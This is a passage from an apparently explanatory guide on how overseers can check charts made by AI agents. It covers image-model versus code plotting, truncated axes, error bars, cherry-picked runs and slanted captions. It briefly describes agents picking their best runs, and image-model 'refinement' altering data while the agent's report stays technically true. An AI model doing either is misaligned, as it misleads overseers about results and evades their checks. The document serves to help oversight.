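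Most of the improvement over simpler methods was also in presentation. Nano Banana Pro, given just the method section and the caption, scored 43.0 for faithfulness. PaperBanana, which uses the same image model, scored 2.8 points higher for faithfulness and 37.2 points higher for conciseness. Three people compared the two on 50 cases without knowing which was which, and preferred PaperBanana 73% of the time and Nano Banana Pro alone 7% of the time. They may have liked the tidier diagrams for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

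All of these scores, except the three people's preferences, come from a model judge looking at method diagrams. On a sample of 50, the judge's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores that two people had agreed on, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is enough to compare averages over 292 diagrams but not to certify any one of them. The most common errors were small, such as an arrow that points the wrong way or starts at the wrong box, and the Critic often missed them. A reversed arrow can change the method shown, so an overseer who knows that an image model drew the diagram should follow every arrow and compare it with the text.

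### Code against image models

For statistical plots, PaperBanana's Visualizer writes Matplotlib code, and the Critic looks at the resulting plot. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with having an image model, Nano Banana Pro, draw the plots directly. The image model's plots were more readable and better looking, but the plots made with code were more faithful and more concise. When they inspected the plots by hand, they found that the image model handled sparse plots well but invented values and repeated elements in dense or complex ones.

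They suggest a hybrid, with image generation for sparse plots and code for dense ones. That may produce the best-looking paper, but it seems like a bad choice for the person checking it. Sparse plots are also the easiest to draw with code, and drawing them as images loses the connection to the table just to make them look nicer.

For diagrams, the evidence on code is more mixed. *GENFIG1* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models draw a paper's opening figure, which usually explains the main idea. Image generation scored 85.2 out of 100 for faithfulness, code for vector graphics scored 65.2, and the human originals scored 99.5. But GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, wrote the code, so the low score reflects that model more than the use of code. *LiveFigure* (2026) found the opposite for accuracy. Its agents' editable diagrams scored 8.29, against 7.06 for GPT-Image-1.5, although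 image models did slightly better on appearance.

It makes sense that code has a clearer advantage for plots than for diagrams. A script that draws a bar chart takes the bar heights from the table. The placement of arrows in a diagram depends on the model's understanding of the method even when a script draws them, so the overseer has to check them against the text either way.

### Refinement

An agent can make an existing chart look better in two ways. It can change the colours and fonts in the plotting script and rerun it, which in the notation above changes $S$ but not $C$. Or it can give the finished picture to an image model with an instruction like "make this look professional". The image model then produces a new picture, any part of which may differ from the old one. This second method is perhaps the easiest way for an error to get past a careful overseer, because the original chart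 may have been correct and the agent can truthfully report that it plotted the results with code.

*ChartE³* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well image models edit charts. The researchers wrote 1,211 instructions for 808 charts. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored each result from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether the image model made the requested change) and consistency (whether everything else stayed the same). The best model was Nano Banana, the predecessor of Nano Banana Pro. Correctness averaged 4.82 for changing colours, 3.56 for changing a value, 3.59 for filtering the data and 3.42 for sorting it. When the researchers classified Nano Banana's failures by hand, 34% were errors in the data.

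For refinement, consistency matters more than correctness. Nano Banana's consistency score for colour changes was also 4.82, and since each edit was scored in whole numbers, at most about 18% of them scored below a perfect 5. So a simple recolouring usually leaves the rest of the chart unchanged, at least by GPT-5.1's scoring. Filtering was riskier, with a consistency score of 4.07.

Software that compares images pixel by pixel won't reliably catch these failures. *Charts Are Not Images*, by Li and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 30,836 chart edits and shows examples of wrong edits that still get high similarity scores. A wrong value can change very few pixels. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the plot might be 800 pixels tall, with an axis from 0 to 100% and bars 100 pixels wide. If refinement moves the new method's bar from 74% to 79%, the bar grows by 40 pixels. That changes only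 4,000 of the million pixels, or 0.4%, although the method's lead grows from 3 points to 8.

One standard measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the images. Higher is more similar. Even if those 4,000 pixels change as much as a pixel can, the MSE is $0.004L^2$ and the PSNR is 24. Nano Banana's average in the ChartE³ tests was 17.5. The chart with the false bar would look like an unusually good edit.

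In the ChartE³ tests, GPT-5.1 also edited the same charts by writing plotting code, and scored 3.97 for correctness against 4.18 for the image model Nano Banana. This seems to favour image models over code, but the comparison rewards a close match with the reference picture, and code that a model writes to imitate a picture can drift from the original's appearance. Such code can also contain numbers that the model has estimated from the heights of the bars. An overseer should therefore insist on the script that reads the results, rather than accept any script that reproduces the figure.

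*Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?* (2026) describes a more careful way to refine figures from papers. The researchers used gpt-image-2.5, a recent OpenAI image model. They kept the original photographs, heat maps, curves and numbers and let the model change what was around them. A different model then compared each revision with the original figure, its caption and the paper's text. Two figures still failed after a first draft and two repairs. In one of them, the revised diagram connected image inputs to the wrong set of instructions. After further checks, the researchers also withdrew and replaced a revision they had already scored.

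PaperBanana also tested refinement. Gemini 3 Pro suggested up to ten improvements to each of the 292 human diagrams, and Nano Banana Pro carried them out. The refined version beat the original on aesthetics in 56% of cases and lost in 37%. That comparison didn't measure whether the refined diagrams were still correct, and since the Stylist reduced faithfulness, some may not have been.

### What to ask for

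An overseer can ask the system how it made a figure, but the answer is another claim to check, and it can prejudice the overseer. *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026) cites research in which people found identical outputs less credible, and judged errors more harshly, when they believed AI had made them. How a figure was made is a reason to look for particular errors, not to reject the figure. It is better to ask for three files.

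The overseer should check the plotting script for the line that loads the data and for any numbers the model typed in directly. Any line that drops or filters rows needs an explanation. If there is no script, an image model may well have drawn the figure. The simplest remedy is to have the system plot the results again with code, which takes a current model about a minute.

**The input table.** A script that loads `results.csv` proves little if nobody has seen the file's contents. The best table is the one closest to the original measurements. In the invented example, that means the 400 passes and failures, because a file with just two percentages could have come from any source. With the script and the table, the overseer can also rerun the code and check whether it produces the same figure. If an image model made the figure, the overseer should also ask for the prompt, which shows whether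 the model had any data to draw.

If a model has restyled a figure, the overseer should put it next to the original, count the bars or boxes in each, and compare the heights, labels and arrows. This takes a few seconds for a chart with two bars, but for a dense plot it may take more time than the restyling saved. In that case, it makes sense to use the original.

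## Reading axes, scales and shapes

After learning how the system made a figure, the overseer next checks whether its design distorts the data. The overseer can often catch this without having the data, by reading the axis.

### A catalogue of chart problems

Lo and colleagues sorted their 74 types of problem into 12 categories, and the categories into five stages: preparing the data, designing the chart, plotting it, perceiving it and interpreting it. Most design distortions arise in the three middle stages. Truncated axes (axes that don't start at zero) were the most common problem in their collection, followed by 3D effects. Dual axes came fourth and uneven tick intervals seventh. Research on misleading charts often uses upside-down axes as an example, but Lo and colleagues found only 19, and 11 of those were versions of the same chart of gun deaths in Florida.

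The ranking partly reflects what people notice and complain about. A later taxonomy based on the public's view of bad charts, *I Came Across a Junk* (2024), lists 76 flaws, of which 38 distort the message. A person with a few minutes needs a shorter list, but software can work through one that long. *MisVisFix* (2025), for example, has language models look for misleading elements using Lo and colleagues' taxonomy.

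### The lie factor

In the 1980s the statistician Edward Tufte proposed a simple measure of how much a chart exaggerates:

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{\text{relative effect shown in the chart}}{\text{relative effect in the data}}.$$

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. For two bars with values $a$ and $b$, on an axis that starts at $t$, the heights are proportional to $a-t$ and $b-t$. Taking $a$ as the baseline, the chart shows a relative difference of $(b-a)/(a-t)$, while the data contain one of $(b-a)/a$. Dividing the first by the second gives

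$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{a}{a-t}.$$

The second value, $b$, cancels out. The exaggeration depends only on how close the axis starts to the baseline. For the invented chart, with the baseline method at 71% and the new method at 74%, it works out as follows:

| Axis starts at | Bar heights | New bar looks taller by | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 and 74 | 4% | 1 |
| 50 | 21 and 24 | 14% | 3.4 |
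| 60 | 11 and 14 | 27% | 6.5 |
| 70 | 1 and 4 | 300% | 71 |

Real charts can be almost this bad. *Truncating the Y-Axis*, a post by the software company Tableau, shows a chart of what would happen to the top US tax rate if the Bush tax cuts expired. The rate would have risen from 35% to 39.6%, but the axis starts at 34%, so the second bar is more than five times as tall as the first and the lie factor is 35.

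The lie factor is a rough measure, partly because it depends on which score is used as the reference. With 74 as the reference instead of 71, the worst chart in the table has a lie factor of 18.5. It also depends on what the agent chose to plot. The new method solves 4% more tasks than the baseline, or equivalently fails on 10% fewer, and an agent could plot either with a lie factor of 1. Lo and colleagues add that Tufte's rule doesn't cover upside-down axes and that it penalizes some legitimate designs, such as log scales and flat maps of the Earth.

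The value axis of a bar chart should start at zero. Matplotlib does this by default, so a cut axis in a Matplotlib bar chart usually means the script has a line such as `plt.ylim(70, 75)`. An overseer who has the script can delete that line and redraw the chart.

### Lines, dots and full-range axes

A bar represents a number by its length, so cutting off the bottom changes the lengths the reader compares. A dot represents a number by its position, and a line by its position and slope, so neither needs an axis that starts at zero.

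Sometimes zero has no useful meaning. A rise from 10°C to 11°C is a 10% increase in Celsius but a 3.6% increase in Fahrenheit. *National Review* once published a chart of global average temperature with an axis that extended to zero, which made global warming almost invisible.

If one AI model is right 99.0% of the time and another 99.9%, the second makes a tenth as many errors. But in a plot 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100%, the dots for the two models are only 0.9 millimetres apart. An overseer who insisted on the full range would probably conclude that the models were equally reliable.

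In fields that report effects in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out individual results are), one recommendation is to make the axis span at least one standard deviation, and preferably 1.5 or more. A much narrower range makes trivial effects look large, and a much wider one hides real effects.

Cutting the y-axis can exaggerate differences in line charts as well as bar charts. In crowdsourced experiments reported in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri found that truncation made differences seem larger in both, even when the chart had explicit visual cues that the axis was cut. A zigzag at the bottom of the axis therefore offers little protection. They suggest choosing the range for either type of chart according to how large a difference would matter. If a three-point lead isn't enough to justify switching to a new method, a line chart in which three points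 fill the whole plot could mislead someone making that decision.

Cut axes are also common in published science. Chiacchia (2021), in *Misleading Visualizations in Social and Personality Psychology*, found that 62% of graphs of rating-scale data didn't show the full scale, and that this was more common in line graphs than in bar graphs. Chiacchia calls all of these graphs misleading, which seems too strict for line graphs.

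Bars that show averages, such as mean response times, can also be misread in a different way. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites research in which one in five people mistook the end of such a bar for the highest measurement in the group. Starting the axis at zero doesn't prevent this mistake, so plotting the individual measurements would be better.

### Scales that change the pattern

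**Direction.** A line on an upside-down axis falls as the numbers rise, which can confuse readers. Rankings are an exception, because readers expect first place at the top. A normal axis can also confuse readers who assume that up is good. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* gives the example of a steeply rising line that looks like rapid growth, but the axis is labeled "Errors", so performance is getting worse.

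**Dual axes.** Some charts have one scale on the left and another on the right. Suppose an agent plots six versions of a system, with accuracy rising from 71% to 74% and cost per task rising from $0.10 to $0.90. If each axis runs from the lowest value in its data to the highest, both lines climb from the bottom left corner to the top right, and accuracy and cost seem to rise at a similar rate. If the cost axis runs from $0 to $9, the cost line looks nearly flat. The designer's choice of scales determines where the lines meet, cross or separate, so those points mean nothing. Lo and colleagues point out that designers often have a good reason to use two axes, because the smaller series would almost disappear on a shared one. Two separate charts, one above the other, keep both series visible without encouraging readers to compare the lines.

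**Log scales.** On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. This suits questions about growth rates but can mislead a reader who wants to know about amounts. For example, each five-point gain in a model's score might take ten times as much computation as the last. With computation on a log scale, the scores form a straight line, so a reader may see steady progress and miss how fast the required computation grows.

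Readers disagree about log scales partly because of what they are used to. Lo and colleagues report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people complained that log scales flattened the curve, while people who had learned to read them found linear scales misleading. Bars on a log scale are harder to defend because the scale has no zero, so their lengths depend on an arbitrary starting point. The bar for 1,000 is twice as long as the bar for 100 if the axis starts at 10, but 1.5 times as long if it starts at 1.

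**Uneven intervals.** An agent might test a model after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 64,000 training steps and space the four results evenly on a chart. If the score rises by two points each time, the chart shows a straight line, even though the first gain took 1,000 steps and the last took 60,000. This can happen by accident if a script loads the step counts as text instead of numbers, because Matplotlib then treats them as categories and spaces them evenly.

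### Areas, depth and colour

If a designer makes a picture twice as tall and keeps its proportions, its area becomes four times as large. In general, when the values have a ratio of $r$ and the designer uses them as heights or radii, the areas have a ratio of $r^2$, and the lie factor is

$$\frac{r^2-1}{r-1} = r+1.$$

That gives 3 for a doubling and about 2 for 74% against 71%.

Even correctly drawn areas are hard to read, a problem that bars avoid. Lo and colleagues cite a psychological law by which perceived size grows roughly as the area to the power of 0.7. If one value is twice another, readers will underestimate the ratio when it is shown by a circle with twice the area, which looks about 1.6 times as big. They will overestimate it when it is shown by a picture with four times the area, which looks about 2.6 times as big.

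3D charts add another error because their nearer parts look larger than the parts behind them. For example, the front slice of a tilted pie chart takes up a larger share of the picture than it has of the data. A third dimension that represents no variable adds no information and can make the chart harder to read.

Colour scales can mislead in the same way as truncated axes. Plotting programs often stretch the colours to fit the data, so a heat map of scores between 71% and 74% can run from the palest shade to the darkest, as can one of scores between 0 and 100%. Two heat maps side by side may therefore use the same dark blue for different values. Dividing a continuous range into separate colours also creates false boundaries. In one of Lo and colleagues' examples, 46.11% is red and 46.12% is blue.

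### What distorted charts do to readers

The lie factor measures how much a chart exaggerates, which may differ from how much it misleads readers. In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015), Pandey and colleagues tested four distorted charts on people recruited online. Participants saw either a distorted or an undistorted chart and answered a question about it, often "how much better?" The distorted charts misled them. According to a student's summary of the paper, the largest effect came from changing a line chart's aspect ratio (its width relative to its height), which makes the same line look steeper or flatter.

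AI reports usually have text next to their charts. *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* (O'Brien, 2017) tested whether accurate text keeps distorted charts from misleading readers. The 256 participants, many from Arizona State University, saw three charts, each with a paragraph that reported the data correctly. Half saw honest charts. The other half saw a bar chart of home sales with an axis starting at 15,000, an upside-down line chart of Americans without health insurance, and a bubble chart that used the values as radii. The distorted charts still had correct numbers printed on them. After each chart left the screen, participants answered a seven-option question about the size of the difference or change.

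The cut bars and the upside-down line changed people's answers, but the bubbles had no statistically significant effect. O'Brien reports p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the distortion did nothing. They were about 0.01 for the line chart and below 0.001 for the bars. (The thesis prints both 0.00008 and 0.0008 for the bars.) P-values don't measure how far wrong people were, but an overseer still can't assume that a correct sentence will stop a distorted chart from misleading people, even when the correct numbers are also on the chart.

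In *The Suggestive Effect of Deceptive Tactics and Titles Used in Data Visualizations*, Lauer and O'Brien (2020) describe a larger experiment, with 329 participants, that added pie charts and exaggerated titles. This time, the distortions misled people on all four types of chart. People who had taken a course on visualising data did no better, and the exaggerated titles made no significant difference to the answers. Their journal article on the experiment, *How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs* (2020), recommends teaching people to question the default settings of plotting software.

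Titles seem to affect where people look. In *What Eye Tracking Can Show Us*, Lauer and Sanchez (2023) tracked the eyes of 57 people who weren't told what to look for. When a graph had an exaggerated title, people spent significantly less time looking at both axes. An overseer who reads "Our method dramatically outperforms the baseline" above a chart may be less likely to notice where the axis starts.

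Expertise and warnings offer limited protection against truncated axes. Across five studies, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated, and the effect persisted after the researchers had taught people about it. PhD students were also susceptible, though those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities when nobody had warned them, and only then.

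### The experiment that found "no effect"

Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Misleading graphs in context*. They showed 247 American adults a line chart of a growing population of "Bluebeaks", a fictional bird in Denmark. Some participants saw an axis that started at zero, and others saw a truncated one. Some read that the bird was endangered, and others read that it was harming the ecosystem. Participants then rated the situation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and estimated the percentage increase.

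The story moved the rating by 1.86 points, and Driessen and colleagues concluded that context matters while the misleading axis had no significant effect. The story's effect is hardly surprising, because more endangered birds are good news and more invasive birds are bad news. A careful reader of either chart should rate the two stories differently, so the difference doesn't show that the axis is harmless.

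Truncating the axis did affect people's estimates of the increase, which are a better test. The correct answer was about 16%. People who saw the normal chart estimated about 19% on average, and those who saw the truncated chart estimated about 29%. In a regression that did not include graph literacy (the ability to read graphs, measured with a four-question test), truncation raised the estimates by 9.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.86 to 12.39.

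Driessen and colleagues say that this effect vanished when they added graph literacy to the model. But they also added an interaction, which lets the effect of truncation vary with literacy. In their final model, the estimated effect for someone with a literacy score of $s$ is

$$5.68 + 1.96\,s$$

percentage points. The 5.68 that they report as non-significant is the effect for someone who scored zero. Few participants were anywhere near zero, so the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from −6.86 to 18.22. The average score was about 1.7, and for a person with that score the formula gives 9.1 points, almost exactly the original effect. The same calculation for the good-or-bad rating gives 0.26 points, compared with 0.25 in the simpler model. The effect of truncation didn't vanish at all. Since the participants saw one chart or the other at random, the simpler model is a perfectly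 good test.

This leaves little disagreement to explain. The sample was about as large as O'Brien's, and Correll and colleagues also found that cut axes exaggerate differences in line charts. A cut axis clearly affected people's answers about how large the increase was, but only slightly affected their answers about whether it was good. The effect on perceived size is the relevant one for an overseer who has to decide whether an improvement is big enough to act on.

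### Correcting a distorted chart

*Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier experiment on how to correct the false impressions that misleading graphs leave. In that experiment, 441 Americans rated the difference between two bars from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big). The real differences were between 10% and 20%. When the axis was cut, ratings averaged 32 points above the typical rating of the honest version.

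The participants then saw one of four kinds of correction: an accurate chart, a visual cue, a written hint about reading the graph, or a warning about possible deceit. Their ratings fell by 12 points on average, and the accurate chart worked best. A week later, 400 of them rated the original misleading charts again, and the ratings were still 6 points lower than the first time. By then, the kind of correction they had seen made no measurable difference. New misleading charts still misled people by 28 points, compared with 32 before any correction. The study had no group without corrections, so even that small improvement might partly come from practice. The participants also rated non-misleading charts lower afterwards, which suggests they had become somewhat more cautious about charts in general.

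The 2026 study surveyed 130 Dutch vocational students and interviewed 10. It used cut bars, 3D pie charts and pictures scaled by height. On average, the misleading versions raised ratings by only 8.4 points. The 3D pies had no detectable effect, although Lauer and O'Brien had found that distorted pies misled people. Seeing a corrected chart lowered the ratings by 10 points. The misleading effect was 6.0 points on new charts, so the students may have learned a little, but those charts were about different topics. Colourful corrections worked about as well as plain ones, and students with higher graph literacy scores were not measurably harder to mislead.

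The interviews help explain why noticing a cut axis isn't enough. Many students saw that the axis didn't start at zero but took it as a given. Only a few also said that the bars didn't match the numbers. After seeing the corrections, the students spotted almost all the cut axes in new bar charts, but often still didn't consider the 3D pies misleading.

The best remedy for an overseer is probably to replot the chart on a suitable axis and judge that version, rather than trying to correct for the distortion by eye. An overseer who doesn't have the plotting script can still redraw a bar chart as a rough sketch on paper if its values are printed on it.

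### A reading order

1. Find where the axis starts. If a bar chart doesn't start at zero, calculate the lie factor or replot it. For a line or dot chart, decide how large a difference would matter and see how big that difference looks.
2. Check the type of scale. Look at the tick marks for a log scale or uneven steps, then for a second axis or one that runs upside down.
3. Read the units, and work out whether higher is better. A rise of "5%" from 70% could mean 73.5% or 75%.
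4. Identify what represents the numbers: length, position, area or colour. For areas, depth effects and stretched colour scales, go by the printed values where there are any.
5. Read the title and other labels last, since an exaggerated title can draw attention away from the axes.

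## Checking uncertainty, selection and captions

A chart with correct numbers and a sensible axis can still mislead because of what its maker left out or what someone wrote next to it. This may be the usual way charts mislead on social media. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 with charts about COVID-19. Most were neutral, such as updates on case numbers. In 1,539 posts, the author used the chart to argue for something, and 1,291 of those arguments (84%) contained a reasoning error.

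Few of these charts would have failed a check of their axes and shapes. Among the posts with reasoning errors, 11% had a chart that broke a common design rule, compared with 13% of the other posts. The author had misread the chart in only ten posts. One of those charts plotted cases in Kansas on two vertical axes, which put the line for counties with mask mandates below the other line, even though those counties had more cases.

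The most common error, in 691 posts, was to infer a cause from the chart. Authors also set an arbitrary threshold for what counts as serious in 453 posts and cherry-picked data in 575 (a post could contain several errors). For example, one author compared US cases in the summer of 2020, before vaccines, with the higher numbers in the summer of 2021, and suggested that vaccination had failed. The comparison left out a sharp fall in cases between the two summers. Another author pointed out that highly vaccinated Iceland had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria, where few people were vaccinated, but Iceland was doing over 200 times as many tests per person.

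The 84% doesn't measure how many readers formed a false belief. Lisnic and colleagues looked for errors in the text of the posts, so they wouldn't have counted a truncated axis that fooled readers if the text showed no sign of it. They first had four people rate how deceptive 400 posts were, but the raters hardly agreed (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The posts also came from people arguing about a pandemic, so they are a poor guide to how often AI agents reason badly. The charts behind bad arguments were about as well designed as the rest, which is a more useful result. Only 7% of the charts that Lo and colleagues collected were faithfully plotted, but they found most of their collection by searching for misleading charts.

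### What error bars measure

The invented chart, with 74% for the new method and 71% for the baseline, gives no idea of how far chance could have moved either number. Charts usually show this with error bars, which are thin lines extending above and below each value. The same line can represent quite different quantities:

- The *standard deviation* measures how much individual results vary around their average.
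- The *standard error* measures how precisely the data determine the average. For $n$ independent results with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
- A *95% confidence interval* for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, or more if there are few results. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average.

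Collecting more data shrinks the standard error and the confidence interval, but individual results go on varying as much as before.

Suppose an agent runs a method five times and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The error bar extends 2 points each way if it shows the standard deviation, 0.9 points if it shows the standard error and 2.5 points if it shows a 95% confidence interval. (With five runs, the confidence interval is 2.78 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96.) Scientists tend to use the standard error, which gives the shortest bar. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* found that 77.6% of papers with bar graphs mostly showed standard errors, and 15.3% standard deviations. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* cites an audit which found that about 13% of a physiology journal's papers with error bars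 never defined them.

The meaning of error bars also depends on which results were used to calculate them. Under a checklist reproduced in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026), authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the random starting point of training or the split between training and test data. Error bars from five runs on the same 200 tasks show how much the method's score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with 200 different tasks.

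### Narrow error bars and large effects

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested how the choice of error bar affects readers. They asked people recruited online to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder further across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and participants could rent a special one that averages 104 metres. The standard deviation of individual slides is 15.3 metres, so the special boulder beats a standard one only 57% of the time.

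Participants saw the two averages with one of two kinds of error bar. The 95% confidence intervals came from 1,000 slides per boulder and extended about 1 metre each way. The 95% prediction intervals, which show where most individual slides land, extended 1.96 standard deviations, or 30 metres. The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. These are the averages for those whose caption described only the error bars in their chart:

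| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay to rent it | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

(The 17.5 is what the boulder is worth to someone who only wants to maximise average winnings, since it raises the chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars by 7 percentage points.) Other participants got a caption that described both kinds of interval, which narrowed the gap in payments to 72 against 54.

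The axis might explain some of this, because it ran from about 99 to 105 metres on the chart with confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 on the other. Hofman and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions. Participants would pay 88 Ice Dollars when they saw confidence intervals, 70 when they saw the same intervals on the wider axis, and 52 when they saw prediction intervals. So the axis accounted for about half of the difference in what people would pay. It had much less effect on their estimates of their chance of winning.

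The second experiment also included a better boulder, which wins 76% of the time. People who saw confidence intervals gave it only a 3-point higher chance of winning than others had given the weaker one, although the true chance was 19 points higher. Among people who saw prediction intervals, the difference was 10 points. Many people who saw confidence intervals had already put the weaker boulder's chance close to 100%, so estimates for the better one could not be much higher.

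Experts make the same mistake as these participants, most of whom were probably not used to reading error bars. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the average could significantly overestimate how well a treatment worked. Showing both gave more accurate impressions.

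An overseer could make this mistake with a very large benchmark. If the agent had tested both methods on 20,000 tasks and got the same percentages, the standard error of the lead would be less than half a point, and the new method would almost certainly be better. But it would still solve only three more tasks in every hundred.

### Whether a three-point lead could be chance

With 200 tasks, the lead is much less certain. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

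$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{200}+\frac{0.71\times 0.29}{200}}\approx 0.045,$$

or about 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −6 to +12 points. The new method could be a great deal better than the baseline or somewhat worse.

But the results are probably not independent, because both methods attempted the same 200 tasks, and tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the overseer has the results for each task, they can use a paired test, which is better at detecting a difference. Tasks that both methods solved or both failed don't show which is better, so the test uses only the tasks that one method solved and the other failed. If the methods are equally good, each is equally likely to have solved any one of those tasks.

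Suppose the new method solved every task the baseline solved, plus six more. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all six differences would favour the same one is 2 in 64, or about 3%, so this is fairly good evidence that the new method is better. The standard error of the lead is now only 1.2 points. Suppose instead that the new method solved 40 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 34 that the baseline solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, and the standard error is 4.3 points, hardly smaller than the original estimate.

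People often check whether the error bars overlap instead. As Hofman and colleagues point out, readers wrongly assume that overlap means no significant difference. In the case with six extra tasks, the two scores have 95% confidence intervals of about 6 points each way, which overlap heavily, yet the paired test still finds a difference at the usual 5% level. A better check is to ask for a single interval around the lead.

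The paired test compares only two particular runs. If the agent ran each method once and scores vary between runs, even a clear result could reverse on a rerun.

### Choosing which results to plot

Suppose that the agent ran the new method five times, ran the baseline once, and plotted the new method's best run. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of $k$ independent runs exceeds the method's true average by this many standard deviations, on average:

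$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. For runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, this gives:

| Number of runs | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

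Picking the best of five runs would account for about 2.3 points of a three-point lead. If the two methods are identical, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best, so the new method would score higher five times out of six.

An error bar on the best run doesn't correct for this, because the agent would calculate it from the 200 tasks in that run and ignore the other four runs. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes the same problem for researchers who try many analyses and report the nicest result, and notes that small samples and imprecise measurements make the overestimate worse. This fits the formula, in which the gain is proportional to the standard deviation. Research agents do sometimes select favourable runs, but detecting this usually requires their code and logs.

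Picking the best run is legitimate if the agent then tests it on new tasks and reports the new score, because the gain from luck on the original tasks doesn't carry over. For example, this is a sensible way to choose between five trained models when the user will deploy only one.

An agent can get the same kind of gain without hiding any runs of its own method:

**Baselines.** Testing three equally good baselines once each and plotting only the lowest score lowers the plotted baseline by 1.7 points on average. If the chart also shows the best of five runs for the other method, two equally good methods appear 4 points apart on average.

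**Time windows.** The agent could end a plot of training progress at whichever of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) shows the biggest lead. This exaggerates the lead, though less than picking the best of ten separate runs would, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar scores. The COVID-19 post that compared two summers chose its dates in the same way.

**Smoothing.** Averaging each point on a curve with its neighbours makes a trend easier to see but hides how noisy the results are. If scores vary independently by 2 points, an average of 16 varies by only 0.5. In the same average, a drop from 74% to 10% at a single checkpoint would appear as a dip of 4 points. Plotting the raw scores faintly behind the smooth curve avoids this.

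**Outliers.** Suppose five runs score 76, 75, 74, 73 and 52. Their average is 70, but without the last run it is 74.5. There may be a good reason to drop that run, such as a server failure. But researchers should set the rule for dropping runs before they see the results, and apply it to the baseline too.

*Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* adds some less visible choices, such as transforming a variable, collecting more data or switching to another outcome. Three baselines, four time windows, three levels of smoothing and two rules for outliers can be combined into 72 different charts, each of which could have correct numbers and a good axis.

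### Titles and captions

The text around a chart can affect what readers take from it. In 2018 and 2019, Ha-Kyung Kong and colleagues studied titles that emphasised only part of a chart's message or contradicted it. *Striking a Balance* (Stokes, Setlur and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants were more likely to recall the slanted message than what the chart showed. They objected only when the slant was especially blatant, such as when the title contradicted the chart, and did not notice that subtler slants influenced what they took away.

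Other experiments suggest that titles have less influence. Stokes and colleagues also describe work by Kim and colleagues, who paired charts with text about either a prominent feature or a minor one. When the text was about a minor feature, readers usually still reported a more prominent one. Lauer and O'Brien's exaggerated titles had no significant effect on people's judgements of size. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, because a title might influence which message people remember without much changing how big a difference looks while they view the chart. If so, an overseer who reads several reports and decides later would be more at risk than one who decides while looking at the chart.

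Stokes and colleagues had 302 people read simple line charts with titles and notes, then write down what they had learned. The text included basic description (such as the topic), statistics and comparisons, overall trends, and outside context such as a political event. People mentioned more statistics and comparisons in their answers when the text contained them than when it gave basic description. The effect of each kind of text also depended on whether it was in the title or near the data. Participants preferred heavily annotated charts to sparser ones. These results mostly support honest annotation, but they also suggest that an arrow marked "+3 points" would draw attention to the lead and away from the missing error bars.

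Adding a warning to a chart may not stop people from misreading it. Lisnic's later work, *Designing Resilient Visualizations Toward More Accurate Data Discourse* (2025), tested labels that alerted people to possible misreadings and found that they didn't prevent them, partly because people saw the data as neutral and the text as biased. Visual additions designed to counter cherry-picking did make people more sceptical, provided they were simple and close to the original way of showing the data. So if a chart leaves out four of five runs, having the agent plot all five as dots is probably better than adding a note about the missing ones.

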